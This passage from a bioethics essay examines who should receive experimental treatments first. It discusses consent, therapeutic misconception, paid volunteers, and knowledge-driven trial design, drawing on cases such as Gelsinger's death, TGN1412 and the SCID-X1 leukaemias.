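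In *Beyond voluntary consent*, Fethe agrees with Jonas that people generally have no duty to volunteer, but argues that favouring those who identify with a project may weaken their consent. Someone devoted to a cause may discount warnings or feel that backing out would be a betrayal. Gelsinger's eagerness puts him high in Jonas's order, but it might also have made a cautious doctor wonder how seriously he was taking the danger.

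### Researchers who go first themselves

Self-experiments have sometimes been very informative and sometimes misleading. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and developed an inflamed stomach, which helped show that the bacterium could cause disease in a healthy person. In 1892 the German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a broth containing cholera bacteria, became only slightly ill, and took this as support for his mistaken view that the bacteria could not cause cholera by themselves.

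Marshall needed only one positive result to show that something was possible, whereas Pettenkofer was trying to show that something did not happen, which one person's case can't establish. A research team that took its own treatment first would have the same problem as Pettenkofer. If the treatment causes a severe reaction in one person in ten, there is about a 59% chance that all five members of a team would escape it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and their good health might reassure patients far more than it should.

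Researchers may also differ from patients in ways that matter. A scientist with a working OTC gene couldn't show whether the vector corrects OTC deficiency. The scientist could reveal a dangerous reaction to the virus, but would have even more healthy years to lose than a mildly ill patient. Earlier infections can also change how a person reacts. One may have protected Pettenkofer, and another may have worsened Gelsinger's reaction.

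Patients might reasonably ask why a team that could safely be its own test group has declined. A researcher's willingness to go first shows sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, Jesse's father says that the Penn investigators were not bad men, but were "blinded by ambition and greed". Researchers who are blind to a danger in this way may be willing to face it themselves.

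Jonas's ideal also works better for the head of a laboratory than for junior staff. Junior scientists may understand an experiment better than almost anyone outside the laboratory but be less free than a stranger to refuse to take part. Van Kempen and colleagues found that hierarchical relationships were among the reasons for thinking that healthy volunteers are open to exploitation. In 2005 the South Korean cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk admitted that two junior members of his team had provided eggs for his research.

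### How many participants mistake research for treatment

If adults should go first because they can consent, it matters how well they understand what they are joining. Grisso (2002), in *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*, describes one of the more careful attempts to find out. Researchers interviewed 225 people who had volunteered for 44 studies at two medical centres, usually before their participation had begun or when it had only just started. Each interview took 30 to 45 minutes. Scorers then searched the whole conversation for two mistaken beliefs:

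- that the researchers would adjust the treatment to the participant's needs in ways the study design didn't allow;
- that the participant would get a medical benefit that was impossible or inconsistent with the design.

Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004) examined how often such mistakes occur and who makes them in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*. *Therapeutic misconception and stem cell research*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, cites Appelbaum's finding that 31% of participants had inaccurate beliefs about the nature of their treatment. This figure can't be assumed to hold for first-in-human trials, because 24 of the 44 studies in the 2004 sample included at least one drug that the FDA had already approved, and the participants averaged more than 14 years of schooling.

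Estimates of how common therapeutic misconception is in early cancer trials vary widely. Pentz, White and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic Misconception, Misestimation and Optimism in Subjects Enrolled in Phase I Trials*, found it in 65 of 95 participants (68%), and more often among people with less education and lower incomes. Nine years later, a team that again included Pentz found it in 12%.

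In *Reassessing the measurement and presence of therapeutic misconception*, Abernethy, Campbell and colleagues (2021) asked 98 phase 1 patients whether the trial aimed mostly to gain knowledge or to help them personally. The main change was a second question, which asked whether patients had taken the first to be about the trial's official purpose or their own reasons for joining. Only 12 patients said the official purpose was to help them. Another 24 were unclear about what one or both questions meant, so the researchers couldn't classify them.

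Even if all 24 had the misconception, the total would be 36 of 98, or 37%, still not much more than half the earlier figure. Many people in the earlier study had probably answered a question about the trial's purpose by giving their own purpose in joining. *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013) makes the related criticism that experts often misinterpret what participants say and that people who want to benefit can still understand how a trial works. The lower figure is more believable, but it isn't entirely comforting, because a quarter of the patients couldn't make sense of a question about why the trial existed.

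Some of the confusion comes from researchers. *Therapeutic misconception in early phase gene transfer trials*, which draws on interviews and consent forms, found that the misconception depended partly on education and disease type, and partly on what staff said about the likelihood of benefit. In a related study, *Uncertain benefit*, half of the lead investigators said they expected their participants to benefit directly. They didn't necessarily tell participants this, but most consent forms were vague about benefit when they could have been clear that it was unlikely. A participant who expects to get better may therefore share the lead investigator's expectation.

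Questions about a trial's purpose can also fail to reveal that participants have been misled about its results. Jesse Gelsinger and his family knew that the trial was meant to help newborns, so he would probably have passed Abernethy's test. Paul Gelsinger, who had extensive experience in science, says that the risks were not hard to understand. But the family had been badly misled about how well the trial was going. Paul recalls that "we totally dropped our guard" after an investigator told them that the latest patient had become 50% better at excreting ammonia.

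In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) noted concerns that correcting participants' mistakes about a trial might make recruitment harder. If that is true of a trial, some of its volunteers are joining only because they have misunderstood it, and the trial depends on consent that researchers shouldn't accept.

### Misunderstanding and hope

A participant can hope to get better without having misunderstood anything. Horng and Grady, in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, distinguish the therapeutic misconception from therapeutic misestimation (getting the chances of benefit or harm wrong) and from optimism. Later researchers have also studied unrealistic optimism, which is expecting to do better than others in the same position. The differences are easier to see with invented examples from a trial in which 5% of participants improve.

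| What a participant might think | Kind of belief | Problem for consent |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctors will change my dose if it doesn't suit me," when the design forbids this | Therapeutic misconception | The participant mistakes research for personal care |
| "About half of us will improve" | Therapeutic misestimation | Depends on the size of the error and what is at stake |
| "Only 5% improve, but I'm more likely than the others to be one of them" | Unrealistic optimism | The participant knows the odds but doesn't apply them |
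| "It probably won't work, but I hope it does" | Hope | None |

According to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, Horng and Grady consider therapeutic misconception a problem in every case, but therapeutic misestimation a problem only in some. The article gives the example of a violinist who greatly underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. The same error would matter less to someone who didn't depend on fine control of their fingers.

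Misjudging a trial's risks and benefits seems to be very common. Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* reports that 89 people in the 2012 study by Pentz and colleagues did so. But 29 people expected less benefit or more risk than others in the trial and joined anyway, which Pentz could not explain. The ASCO Post's *Unrealistic optimism poses ethical challenges may affect informed consent process* describes another study of early cancer trials, in which most participants said they understood the purpose of the research, yet many were unrealistically optimistic about themselves.

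One way to judge such an error is to ask whether correcting it would change the decision. Suppose two patients join a trial, each believing it has a 50% chance of shrinking their tumour, when the true chance is 5%. The first would join only if the chance were above 20%, while the second would accept any chance, however low. Correcting the error would lead the first patient to refuse but would not change the second's decision. The second patient's consent is still open to doubt, because no figure would have led them to refuse.

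### Feeling that there is no choice

Some cancer patients describe their position in almost exactly this way. *Decision-making and autonomy among participants in early-phase cancer immunotherapy trials* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 people with advanced cancer in Toronto. All but one had joined an early trial of immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against the cancer. Some saw the trial as an opportunity and compared its side effects with those of chemotherapy. Others thought they had no alternative, including a woman with colon cancer who said, "We're out of options."

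Doctors and trial procedures could add to the pressure without anyone meaning to. One patient's oncologist told him he would be "foolish not to take it". Another was told after a series of tests that he was a perfect candidate, and he called joining a "no brainer". Some felt rushed because the trial had only a few places. Many heard about the trial immediately after learning that their cancer had returned or that treatment had stopped working.

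Avery and colleagues think that all of these patients had some autonomy and that staff should do more to support it, for example by discussing palliative care before or during recruitment. But the researchers couldn't recruit people who had declined or left a current early trial, so the interviews can't show how easy it was to refuse.

A dying adult can feel as unable to refuse as the parent of a dying child, which weakens any simple ranking of adults' consent above parents' consent. The adults in the Penn trial were in a better position to refuse than either, because their disease was under control and they could carry on as before.

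### People who have been ill for years

Scholars disagree about whether people with advanced disease are especially prone to the therapeutic misconception or are protected from it by long experience with their diagnosis. According to one publication reviewed by van Kempen and colleagues, doctors accept these patients' consent in other settings, so researchers have little reason to reject it.

The two sides may be talking about different people, since how advanced a disease is doesn't determine how long someone has known about it. A person may have had a severe condition for decades or learned of a terminal illness last week. Five publications describe newly diagnosed or newly disabled people as more prone to the misconception. Someone who has just lost the use of their legs doesn't yet know what life will be like and may overestimate how bad it will be. A person who has lived with the same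 injury for ten years has a much better idea of what they would be risking.

These are mostly arguments with little measurement behind them, and living with a disease doesn't give someone experience of an untried treatment. Still, the point about time seems sound and fits the OTC case well. The adults had lived with their disease and its treatment, whereas a newborn's parents might have had only a few days to learn what the disease was. In slower diseases, researchers can give parents more time by waiting before they invite anyone to join, but they can't wait long when rising ammonia is damaging a baby's brain.

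### Paying healthy volunteers

Healthy adults don't face the pressure of illness, but most of them want to be paid. Gibbs, Merz and colleagues (2007) observed that industry pays healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials but rarely pays cancer patients. The usual objection to payment is that it tempts people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

The review of the risk matters more than the fee. If reviewers have established that the risk is reasonable, this objection is rather weak, since people often take on unpleasant or dangerous work for money. An unreasonable risk is unacceptable even if some people would take it for nothing.

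But payment can increase the risk. Four publications in van Kempen's review warn that paid volunteers may hide health problems that would disqualify them. Suppose 1 applicant in 50 has a heart condition that raises the risk of death in a trial from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If everyone with the condition admits it and the researchers exclude them, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If they all hide it and join, the average risk is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 10,000, which is about three times the risk the trial's reviewers approved.

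Some volunteers also join several trials at once or leave too little time between them. The drugs may then interact, which endangers the volunteers and distorts the results that later patients rely on.

It is better to pay participants for each visit than only at the end, because a final fee penalises anyone who leaves early. For an irreversible intervention, a promise of lifelong care for any injury seems more useful than a large fee, because it gives the most to those who are harmed most.

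### What consent can permit

Consent changes what researchers may do to someone, but it doesn't make a pointless or reckless experiment worthwhile. A researcher who infuses a virus into a volunteer causes the risk and needs a good reason for doing so, beyond the volunteer's willingness. A volunteer might object that this is paternalistic, since people are free to climb dangerous mountains for fun, but a climber doesn't need anyone else to create the danger.

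Living kidney donation shows that consent can make a large difference. Surgeons remove healthy kidneys from willing adults to help someone else, but would not normally take one from a young child. They won't take a healthy person's heart, even if that person is willing. Consent therefore seems to matter most for risks that are too great to impose on someone who can't agree to them but not too great for a willing adult.

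This suggests two limits on the harm that researchers may cause for other people's benefit, a low one for recipients who can't consent and a higher one for those who can. The possibilities below use the earlier figures for a treatment with a 5% risk of death.

| | The adult's 3 years is within the higher limit | The adult's 3 years is above the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The newborn's 0.05 years is within the lower limit** | Either may go first, and the newborn loses less | Only the newborn may go first |
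| **The newborn's 0.05 years is above the lower limit** | Only the adult may go first | Nobody may go first |

The case for adults is decisive only in the bottom-left box. Kidney donation gives a rough idea of whether the adult in the example belongs there. Even if the operation killed 1 donor in 1,000, which is higher than most estimates, donors with 40 good years ahead would lose an average of 0.04 years each. The adult in the example would lose 75 times as much on average, in a trial that might help nobody. It is hard to believe that consent could make that acceptable.

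But if the risk of death was 1 in 10,000, as Savulescu estimated for Gelsinger, the adult in the example would expect to lose 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.006 years, much less than the donor's 0.04. At that level of risk, asking willing adults was reasonable. The defence of the Penn team's choice therefore depends on how dangerous the treatment was, which the trial was supposed to find out. Volunteers can agree to face an unknown risk if researchers tell them it is unknown, but reviewers still have to judge how bad it could plausibly be.

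### When nobody can withdraw

Participants in ordinary trials can withdraw if they change their minds. In interviews by Avery and colleagues, both desperate and hopeful participants described this right as a failsafe that made it easier to take the risk. One man who thought he had no choice about joining said it was "nice to know that I could have walked away at any time".

The right to withdraw can greatly reduce the danger of a drug that people take repeatedly. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of causing damage equivalent to losing 5 good years, but early symptoms allow four out of five of those affected to stop in time. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1 years. For a single irreversible infusion with the same risk, it would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years, because nobody could stop. A participant who assumes that withdrawing would still protect them could therefore underestimate the expected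 harm by a factor of five.

After such an infusion, a participant can withdraw only from later steps, such as blood tests, biopsies and visits. Within a day of his infusion, Gelsinger was too ill to reconsider, and leaving the trial would not have removed the virus.

Consent forms for irreversible interventions should specify what participants can still refuse afterwards. Participants also need more time and help beforehand, because there will be no later dose at which to reconsider. Researchers could require a waiting period, ask participants to explain the trial in their own words, and arrange a conversation with someone who has no stake in recruitment. Milstein has suggested using patient advocates to explain the science. Researchers should also share any new results from earlier participants with the next one before the infusion.

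Withdrawing from follow-up can be dangerous. A person who leaves the study the day after receiving a gene therapy still has the therapy in their body, but may no longer have anyone watching for side effects. Researchers should arrange care that continues even if the participant stops contributing data, so that nobody has to remain a research subject to keep seeing a doctor who understands what was done to them.

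## The case for starting where most can be learned, and going slowly

A willing adult can take a dangerous treatment without researchers learning anything from it. The dose might be too small to have an effect, or the participant might have so many other illnesses that doctors can't tell what the treatment did. Researchers would then have to expose more people to answer the same question. If the purpose of a first trial is knowledge, there is a case for choosing the recipients who would let researchers answer that question with the fewest people harmed.

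Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University, has worked out this case in the most detail. His 2012 framework starts from the premise that a series of early trials should expose as few people to as little risk as possible while still producing adequate evidence for a larger trial. In *New oncology trial designs and equipoise* (2026), he expresses a similar idea as a ratio, the information gained per patient enrolled.

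### Finding the limits of a treatment

In the lecture that Bunnik and colleagues describe, Kimmelman said that all drugs, surgeries and devices are "born guilty", meaning that they are poisons until somebody learns how to use them. A drug becomes useful only with the right dose, schedule, route, accompanying treatments, monitoring and kind of patient. Kimmelman calls this combination an "intervention ensemble" and each thing that investigators can vary a "dimension".

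The hepatitis C drug telaprevir shows why the combination of drugs matters. In the first trials, it reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, but in most patients the virus soon rebounded. In a later small trial, investigators combined it with two standard drugs, and the response lasted.

Once investigators have a combination that seems to work, they still need to know how far they can depart from it. For dose, Kimmelman describes the search roughly as follows:

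1. Investigators start at a dose where the knowledge they expect to gain is worth the risk and burden.
2. They raise the dose until they see the effect they want, which marks the lower limit.
3. They keep raising it until the balance of effect and toxicity is no longer acceptable, which marks the upper limit.
4. They stop there, well before the risks exceed anything that the knowledge could justify.

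Investigators find the lower limit of a dose range by giving the first groups too little and the upper limit by giving the last group too much. The same applies to timing. Suppose a drug protects the brain if patients receive it within four hours of a stroke. Doctors won't know whether to give it to someone who arrives after six hours unless investigators have treated some people that late, and the drug may do nothing for those people.

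Leaving a limit untested also has drawbacks. The cancer drug cetuximab blocks a receptor called EGFR, so before it was licensed its developers tested it only in colorectal cancer patients whose tumours carried the receptor. Doctors later found that having the receptor made no difference to how patients responded. The developers had relied on a theory about who would benefit and never enrolled the patients who could have disproved it.

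Kimmelman doesn't ask investigators to find every limit. The exact limits may hardly matter if a drug is cheap and very safe, and looking for them may be unethical if harm rises very steeply above the useful dose.

### Why a first trial isn't treatment

Kimmelman's rule that benefit to one patient can't justify harm to another applies even when a trial's participants gain on average. Suppose 30 people join a trial of three doses. Ten get too little and gain nothing, ten get the right dose and gain five months of life each, and ten get too much and lose three months each. Together they gain 20 months, or about 0.7 months per person. But only the ten who got the right dose benefit, so on Kimmelman's view their gain can't justify the harm to the ten who got too much.

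In an escalating trial, the people who join first get a dose that probably does nothing, and the people who join last get one chosen to find out where serious harm begins. This weakens the reply that joining is a good bet for everyone because nobody knows at the outset who will be in which group. That reply would be fairly persuasive if investigators drew the doses by lot, and it is stronger when they randomise patients between two doses that could both work. Kimmelman extends his argument to those trials too, but it is less convincing there because each patient has the average prospect.

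So the risk has to be justified by knowledge. This may look inconsistent, since knowledge also benefits other people, namely future patients. The most plausible answer is that investigators can openly ask participants to contribute to knowledge, and participants can accept that purpose as their own. Investigators can honestly say "You may be harmed so that we can learn the safe dose", but "This trial is good for you" is false for some of the people who hear it, even if it is true on average.

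Kimmelman calls some implications of his view unsettling. About 0.5% of participants in phase 1 cancer trials die from the drug, and almost the same proportion of people in trials of cell transplants for Parkinson's disease die from a brain haemorrhage. If he is right, investigators can't excuse these deaths by saying the patients were getting a chance of treatment.

His view also makes a wasted trial much harder to excuse. If knowledge is the justification, a study that stops early or never reports its results has exposed people to danger for very little. In *Ethical Dimensions of FIH Gene Transfer Trials*, a set of slides for a talk, Kimmelman counts 31 early terminations among 399 phase 1 gene transfer trials, 13 of them because the study was no longer feasible and 8 because of recruitment. He also cites a haemophilia trial that enrolled only 6 of a planned 18 people. An 8% termination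 rate isn't alarming, but some completed trials also produce little knowledge. In an early trial of gene transfer for Parkinson's disease, the investigators compared two doses and varied nothing else. When the next trial missed its main goal, they suggested that they might have measured the result too soon or should have treated a second part of the brain, but they couldn't tell because they had not explored either possibility earlier.

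### Volunteers with a stable disease

The Penn team chose adults with a controlled form of their disease partly because data from dying newborns would have been confusing. *Stable ethics* (Kimmelman, 2007) makes a general case for enrolling volunteers whose illness still responds to standard treatment in new gene transfer trials.

Van Kempen and colleagues list Kimmelman's reasons for starting with stable volunteers. They produce cleaner data, are less prone to the therapeutic misconception and had better safety records in earlier trials. They might also gain access to something better than their current treatment. He also thought, in a way reminiscent of Jonas, that their moral aims are closer to those of the investigators. Someone who is managing well can more easily join to find something out than a desperate patient who wants to be cured. He acknowledged, however, that sicker patients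 face a lower relative risk.

Kimmelman's book *Gene Transfer and the Ethics of First-in-Human Research* (2009) uses haemophilia B as its example. People with this disease lack a clotting protein. Investigators can put the missing gene into accessible tissue such as muscle, because the protein travels in the blood wherever the body makes it. They can measure the protein with a simple blood test, and a level of only 5% of normal makes severe disease mild. The animal models are unusually good. Patients can already inject the protein, so few join a trial out of desperation, and many are wary of medical promises because contaminated blood products harmed so many people with haemophilia.

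But a stable patient risks losing that stability, and some volunteers in the trials had stronger immune reactions than expected. In one trial, investigators found traces of the vector in the semen of six out of seven men, which meant they might pass it to partners or children. The traces disappeared and the men's sperm appeared to be unmodified, but nobody had known beforehand that this would happen.

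Seeking clean data also narrows the group that researchers learn about. *How to discuss gene therapy for haemophilia?* describes trials limited to adults who had already used clotting protein for at least 50 days, and most of the trials also required normal liver and kidney function. The trials generally excluded people with antibodies against the protein, who make up about a third of those with haemophilia A. They also excluded anyone with antibodies to the virus that carries the gene. A volunteer who receives a dose too weak to work could develop antibodies to the virus, and would then be ineligible for an effective dose.

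Better data don't automatically make up for larger losses. Suppose a treatment causes liver failure in 10% of recipients. In a trial of 29 stable patients who would otherwise never develop it, there is about a 95% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95), and a single case would be a clear warning. If 30% of very sick patients develop liver failure anyway, the treatment raises this to 37% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and investigators would need nearly 300 patients, about ten times as many, to detect the difference fairly reliably.

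If a trial needs ten times as many sick patients as stable ones, and each sick patient stands to lose a fifth as much, the stable group will lose less in total. But in the earlier comparison of a dying newborn with a mildly ill adult, the newborn stood to lose only a sixtieth as much, so ten times as many newborns would still lose far less in total than the adults. The argument from better data therefore works when the two groups' potential losses are fairly close, or when the sicker group can't answer the question.

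### The dispute over HIV cure trials

Antiretroviral drugs control HIV for as long as people take them, but some virus stays dormant in the body and usually returns if they stop. Researchers looking for a cure often need participants whose virus is already under control, and may ask them to pause their drugs to see if the virus comes back. These participants are informative because their treatment is working, which also means they have a lot to lose.

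*Ethics of HIV cure research* describes most participants in cure trials as "otherwise healthy volunteers" and contrasts them with patients early in the epidemic, for whom a dangerous trial was often the best chance of survival. People with HIV now have effective, well-tolerated treatment, and many cure studies offer little or no chance of a cure, so researchers have become very cautious about what they test in people. There is still no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. In interviews for *Considerations for designing and implementing combination HIV cure trials*, a bioethicist and a regulator both said that effective treatment lowers the risk researchers may ask people to take, and several interviewees wanted extensive animal evidence first.

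Some researchers have proposed starting with people who have HIV and are close to death. *Ethical considerations for HIV cure-related research at the end of life* supports this for drugs that reactivate dormant virus and for treatments that use the immune system, but opposes it for stem cell transplants that require intensive chemotherapy and radiation, which would be too harsh for someone who is dying.

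If gene editing causes cancer after several years, participants who die within months will never show it. They can still help researchers learn how to deliver the editing tools safely to different tissues, including the brain. Both sides can therefore be right, because dying participants may be the better choice for studying delivery, while only people with years ahead of them can show whether a cure is lasting and safe. This doesn't settle how much a healthy person on treatment may risk to help researchers study a cure's long-term effects.

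### Who should have received Geron's cells

A similar disagreement arose over the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. Geron had turned the stem cells into early forms of the cells that wrap nerve fibres in myelin, an insulating layer, and surgeons injected these into damaged spinal cords. According to *Progenitor Cell Therapy for the Treatment of Central Nervous System Injury*, the trial was open only to adults with a complete injury at chest level who could be injected 7 to 14 days after being hurt. The FDA had delayed the trial because some treated animals developed cysts.

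Bretzner, Gilbert and colleagues (2011), in *Target Populations for First-In-Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in Spinal Cord Injury*, argued that other groups might be better first recipients than recently injured people. One concern was that recently injured people sometimes recover a little on their own, and a side effect of the cells could take away that recovery. The table lists the main candidates.

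| Candidates | What they could lose | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| People with a long-standing complete injury | Almost no chance of natural recovery | Whether the cells and the surgery are safe |
| People with a recent complete injury (Geron's choice) | A small chance of some natural recovery | Safety in the kind of injury Geron hoped to treat |
| People with a recent incomplete injury | Remaining feeling or movement, and a better chance of recovery | Whether the treatment works |
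| People with primary progressive multiple sclerosis, which damages myelin | Remaining function | Perhaps both safety and benefit |

Bretzner and colleagues suggested the first group for a safety trial, people with recent incomplete injuries for a trial of benefit, and possibly people with multiple sclerosis for a combined trial. They also worried about the consent of people who had been paralysed for only a week or two.

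In *Response to Frederic Bretzner et al*, Wirth, Lebkowski and Lebacqz (2011) defended Geron's choice and described safeguards in the consent process. One of their reasons, according to van Kempen and colleagues, was a better balance of risk and benefit in the preclinical data. Solbakk and Zoloth also replied to Bretzner and colleagues. According to Kimmelman, their side argued that the choice made sense because recently injured people were more likely to benefit.

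Natural recovery is a problem for the data as well as for the patients. Suppose one recently injured person in ten regains some function without treatment. The chance that at least one of five participants will do so is then about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one of the five improved, the investigators would learn almost nothing about the cells, although patients and newspapers might well credit the cells with the recovery.

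At the start, Geron needed to know how to deliver the cells, what dose was safe and whether a short course of immune suppression would prevent rejection. Kimmelman suggested that if the company could answer those questions at lower risk by studying people with long-standing injuries, it might have started with them, then moved to recently injured people once it needed signs of benefit.

The trial's outcome mostly supports him. Geron stopped it in 2011 for financial reasons. *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy* says four people had received the cells by then, while *Therapeutic Application of Pluripotent Stem Cells* gives results for five, who tolerated the cells well, showed no detectable immune response and had no significant change in neurological function. But the dose was five to ten times below the range researchers expected to work, so a better chance of benefiting was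 a poor reason for choosing recently injured participants.

Geron's side could argue that a safe result in an old injury might not carry over to a recent one, because old injuries have scar tissue and recent ones are inflamed, so the cells might behave differently. That is a good reason to test safety again in recently injured people, but not obviously a reason to begin with them. Money is a more serious problem for Kimmelman's order. He admits that a company that can afford only one early trial may have to bet on one or two combinations. If a company ran out of money after a safety trial in old injuries, it would never have tested the cells in the patients it hoped to help.

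Later trials have used several different orders. In 2015 another company, Asterias, began giving rising doses of Geron's type of cell to people with complete injuries in the neck. Two trials of a different cell line, described in *Long-term safety and clinical outcomes from a single-site phase 1 study* and *Long-term clinical and safety outcomes from a single-site phase 1 study*, enrolled seven people whose complete injuries were one to two years old. Investigators had also tested that cell line in 18 people with the fatal nerve disease ALS. *Neural stem cells* reports that they started with patients who could no longer walk, moved on to patients who could, and only then began injecting the neck as well as the lower back. Each later step put more of the participants' remaining abilities at risk, but by then the investigators had some evidence from the step before.

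### Six men in London

Choosing informative recipients does little good if researchers treat the next person before seeing what happened to the last one. In March 2006, researchers at a private trial unit in a London hospital gave TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. All six men given the antibody were ill within 90 minutes, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

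The staff left ten minutes between men, so they reached all eight in little more than an hour, about as long as the reaction took to appear. If they had waited until the next day to treat a second man, one man would have been harmed instead of six.

Healthy volunteers were a fairly ordinary choice for such a trial, because they have no illness to confuse the results. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* even describes the goal of these studies as inducing harm, to find out which doses people tolerate. Most of the harms are mild and short-lived, partly because investigators start with doses that should do almost nothing.

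The London researchers thought they had done so, since monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger. But later calculations suggested that the human dose was enough to occupy most of the antibody's targets in the body. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* (Kimmelman and London, 2011) criticises planners for looking only at studies of the treatment in question, when earlier drugs that act on related biological pathways may be just as relevant. For TGN1412, one such drug was muromonab, an older antibody that binds to T cells. Doctors already knew that it could cause a dangerous release of immune chemicals.

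*Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* quotes a rule from Kimmelman's book that first trials should never exceed "a modest translational distance" from the laboratory evidence. Even a dose 500 times smaller than a monkey's was not a short step, because the human and monkey immune systems differed in the way that mattered.

In December 2006, an expert group that the British government set up after the trial recommended treating the first recipients of such drugs one after another, with enough time between them to see a reaction. It also recommended basing the first dose of a high-risk drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on the amount animals tolerate. The European Medicines Agency adopted similar guidance in 2007 and strengthened it in 2017, after a man died in a drug trial in Rennes, France. Investigators now commonly treat one person,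 often alongside another who gets a placebo, before treating the rest of a group.

How much it helps to treat people one at a time depends on how common the harm is. Suppose investigators treat six people, each with a probability *p* of serious harm. If they treat everyone together, they should expect 6*p* people to be harmed. If they treat one person at a time, wait long enough for harm to appear, and stop at the first serious harm, the expected number is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶.

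| Risk to each recipient | Expected number harmed, all treated together | Expected number harmed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.059 |

Treating people one at a time can prevent many injuries when nearly everyone reacts badly, as in London. When the risk is 1%, it prevents almost none in a group of six, because the intervention will rarely harm more than one of them. It is an easy precaution against a disaster, but a clean result from six people is only weak evidence about less common harms.

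### What a few healthy recipients prove

If the first few recipients avoid serious harm, that can easily be luck, as with the first 17 volunteers at Penn. If a treatment seriously harms 10% of the people who receive it, there is still about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the first ten will be seriously harmed.

Researchers can turn this around and ask how high the risk could be if *n* people have come to no harm. When the true risk is *p*, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

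(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Recipients, none harmed | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If the risk were above this limit, a result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% chance that the risk is below the limit. The approximation is poor for very small groups, but the exact limits are still high. If ten people receive a treatment and all stay healthy, it could still seriously harm a quarter of the people who get it.

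Many cancer trials raise the dose after only three patients. *Phase I trials of antitumour agents* calls this the "3 + 3" design. Usually, investigators raise the dose if none of the three has a serious reaction. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose and raise it if none of those three has a serious reaction. When each patient's true risk of a serious reaction is 30%, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.7³, or about 49%. That chance may be tolerable for a cancer drug that patients can stop taking, but the design is a weak safeguard for an infusion that doctors can't reverse.

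These calculations also assume that the recipients are alike in the ways that matter, that they received the same dose, and that enough time has passed for any harm to appear. In gene therapy, the last assumption has sometimes been badly wrong.

### Leukaemia after the cure

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) are born with almost no working immune system, and without treatment they usually die in infancy. In 1999, a team in Paris began taking blood-forming cells from affected boys, using a retrovirus to add a working copy of the faulty gene, and returning the cells. Unlike the adenovirus used at Penn, a retrovirus inserts its gene into the patient's chromosomes. Most of the boys developed working immune systems, and many could live at home like other children.

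In 2002, about two and a half years after his treatment, one of the boys developed leukaemia, and another did within months. In several cases, the virus had inserted its gene beside one that can drive the growth of white blood cells. Across the Paris trial and a similar one in London, five of the first 20 boys developed leukaemia between two and nearly six years after treatment, and one of them died. Kimmelman's book uses five such cases and Gelsinger's death as its main examples of risk in gene transfer.

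The gap between patients that would have protected the men in London would not have helped here. Suppose a team treats one child every four months and the first leukaemia appears 30 months after the first treatment. By then the team has treated eight children, all of whom had seemed well. Four months between patients is slow by the standards of most trials, but it is far too short to reveal this harm before the next child is treated.

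A longer wait is also only useful if the team has treated enough children before it. If the risk of leukaemia is 25%, as it was in those first 20 boys, there is a 56% chance (0.75²) that neither of two treated children would develop it, however long the team watched them. With five children, the chance that none would develop it is about 24%. A cautious team might therefore treat five boys and then wait six years before treating a sixth.

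Some statistical designs let investigators continue a trial while they wait for late effects. In one common version, a patient who has been well for one year of a three-year observation period counts as a third of a full result. That works reasonably well if harm is equally likely at any time. It would have been misleading with SCID-X1, because none of the five leukaemias appeared in the first two years, so the boys' early good health was almost worthless as evidence about cancer. Investigators need some idea of how a treatment could cause harm to know how long to watch. A retrovirus that inserts itself into chromosomes is a reason to look for cancer over many years. The people who received Geron's cells were to be monitored for 15 years.

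For boys with SCID-X1, waiting six years would also have been deadly. Some had a matched donor for a transplant, but others could have only a riskier transplant from a partly matched donor. The next volunteers with haemophilia or HIV already have a treatment that works, so they lose much less by waiting. Besides giving clean data, starting with a stable disease therefore leaves time to look for late harm, because the first recipients live long enough to show it and later volunteers can wait for the results.

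*What is the potential of oligodendrocyte progenitor cells to successfully treat human spinal cord injury?* cites the French leukaemias as a warning that a failure in Geron's trial could set back all of stem cell medicine. In early 2003, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had approved the Penn trial, recommended a compromise for SCID-X1: until researchers knew more, they should offer this kind of gene therapy only to children whose transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor.

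## Fairness in who bears the first risks and who gets early access

For a boy with SCID-X1 and no suitable donor, a place in the gene therapy trial was probably his best chance of growing up. A place in the Penn trial offered participants only risk. Researchers can therefore be unfair either by placing the risks of dangerous trials on people who are easy to recruit or by excluding people whom a trial could save.

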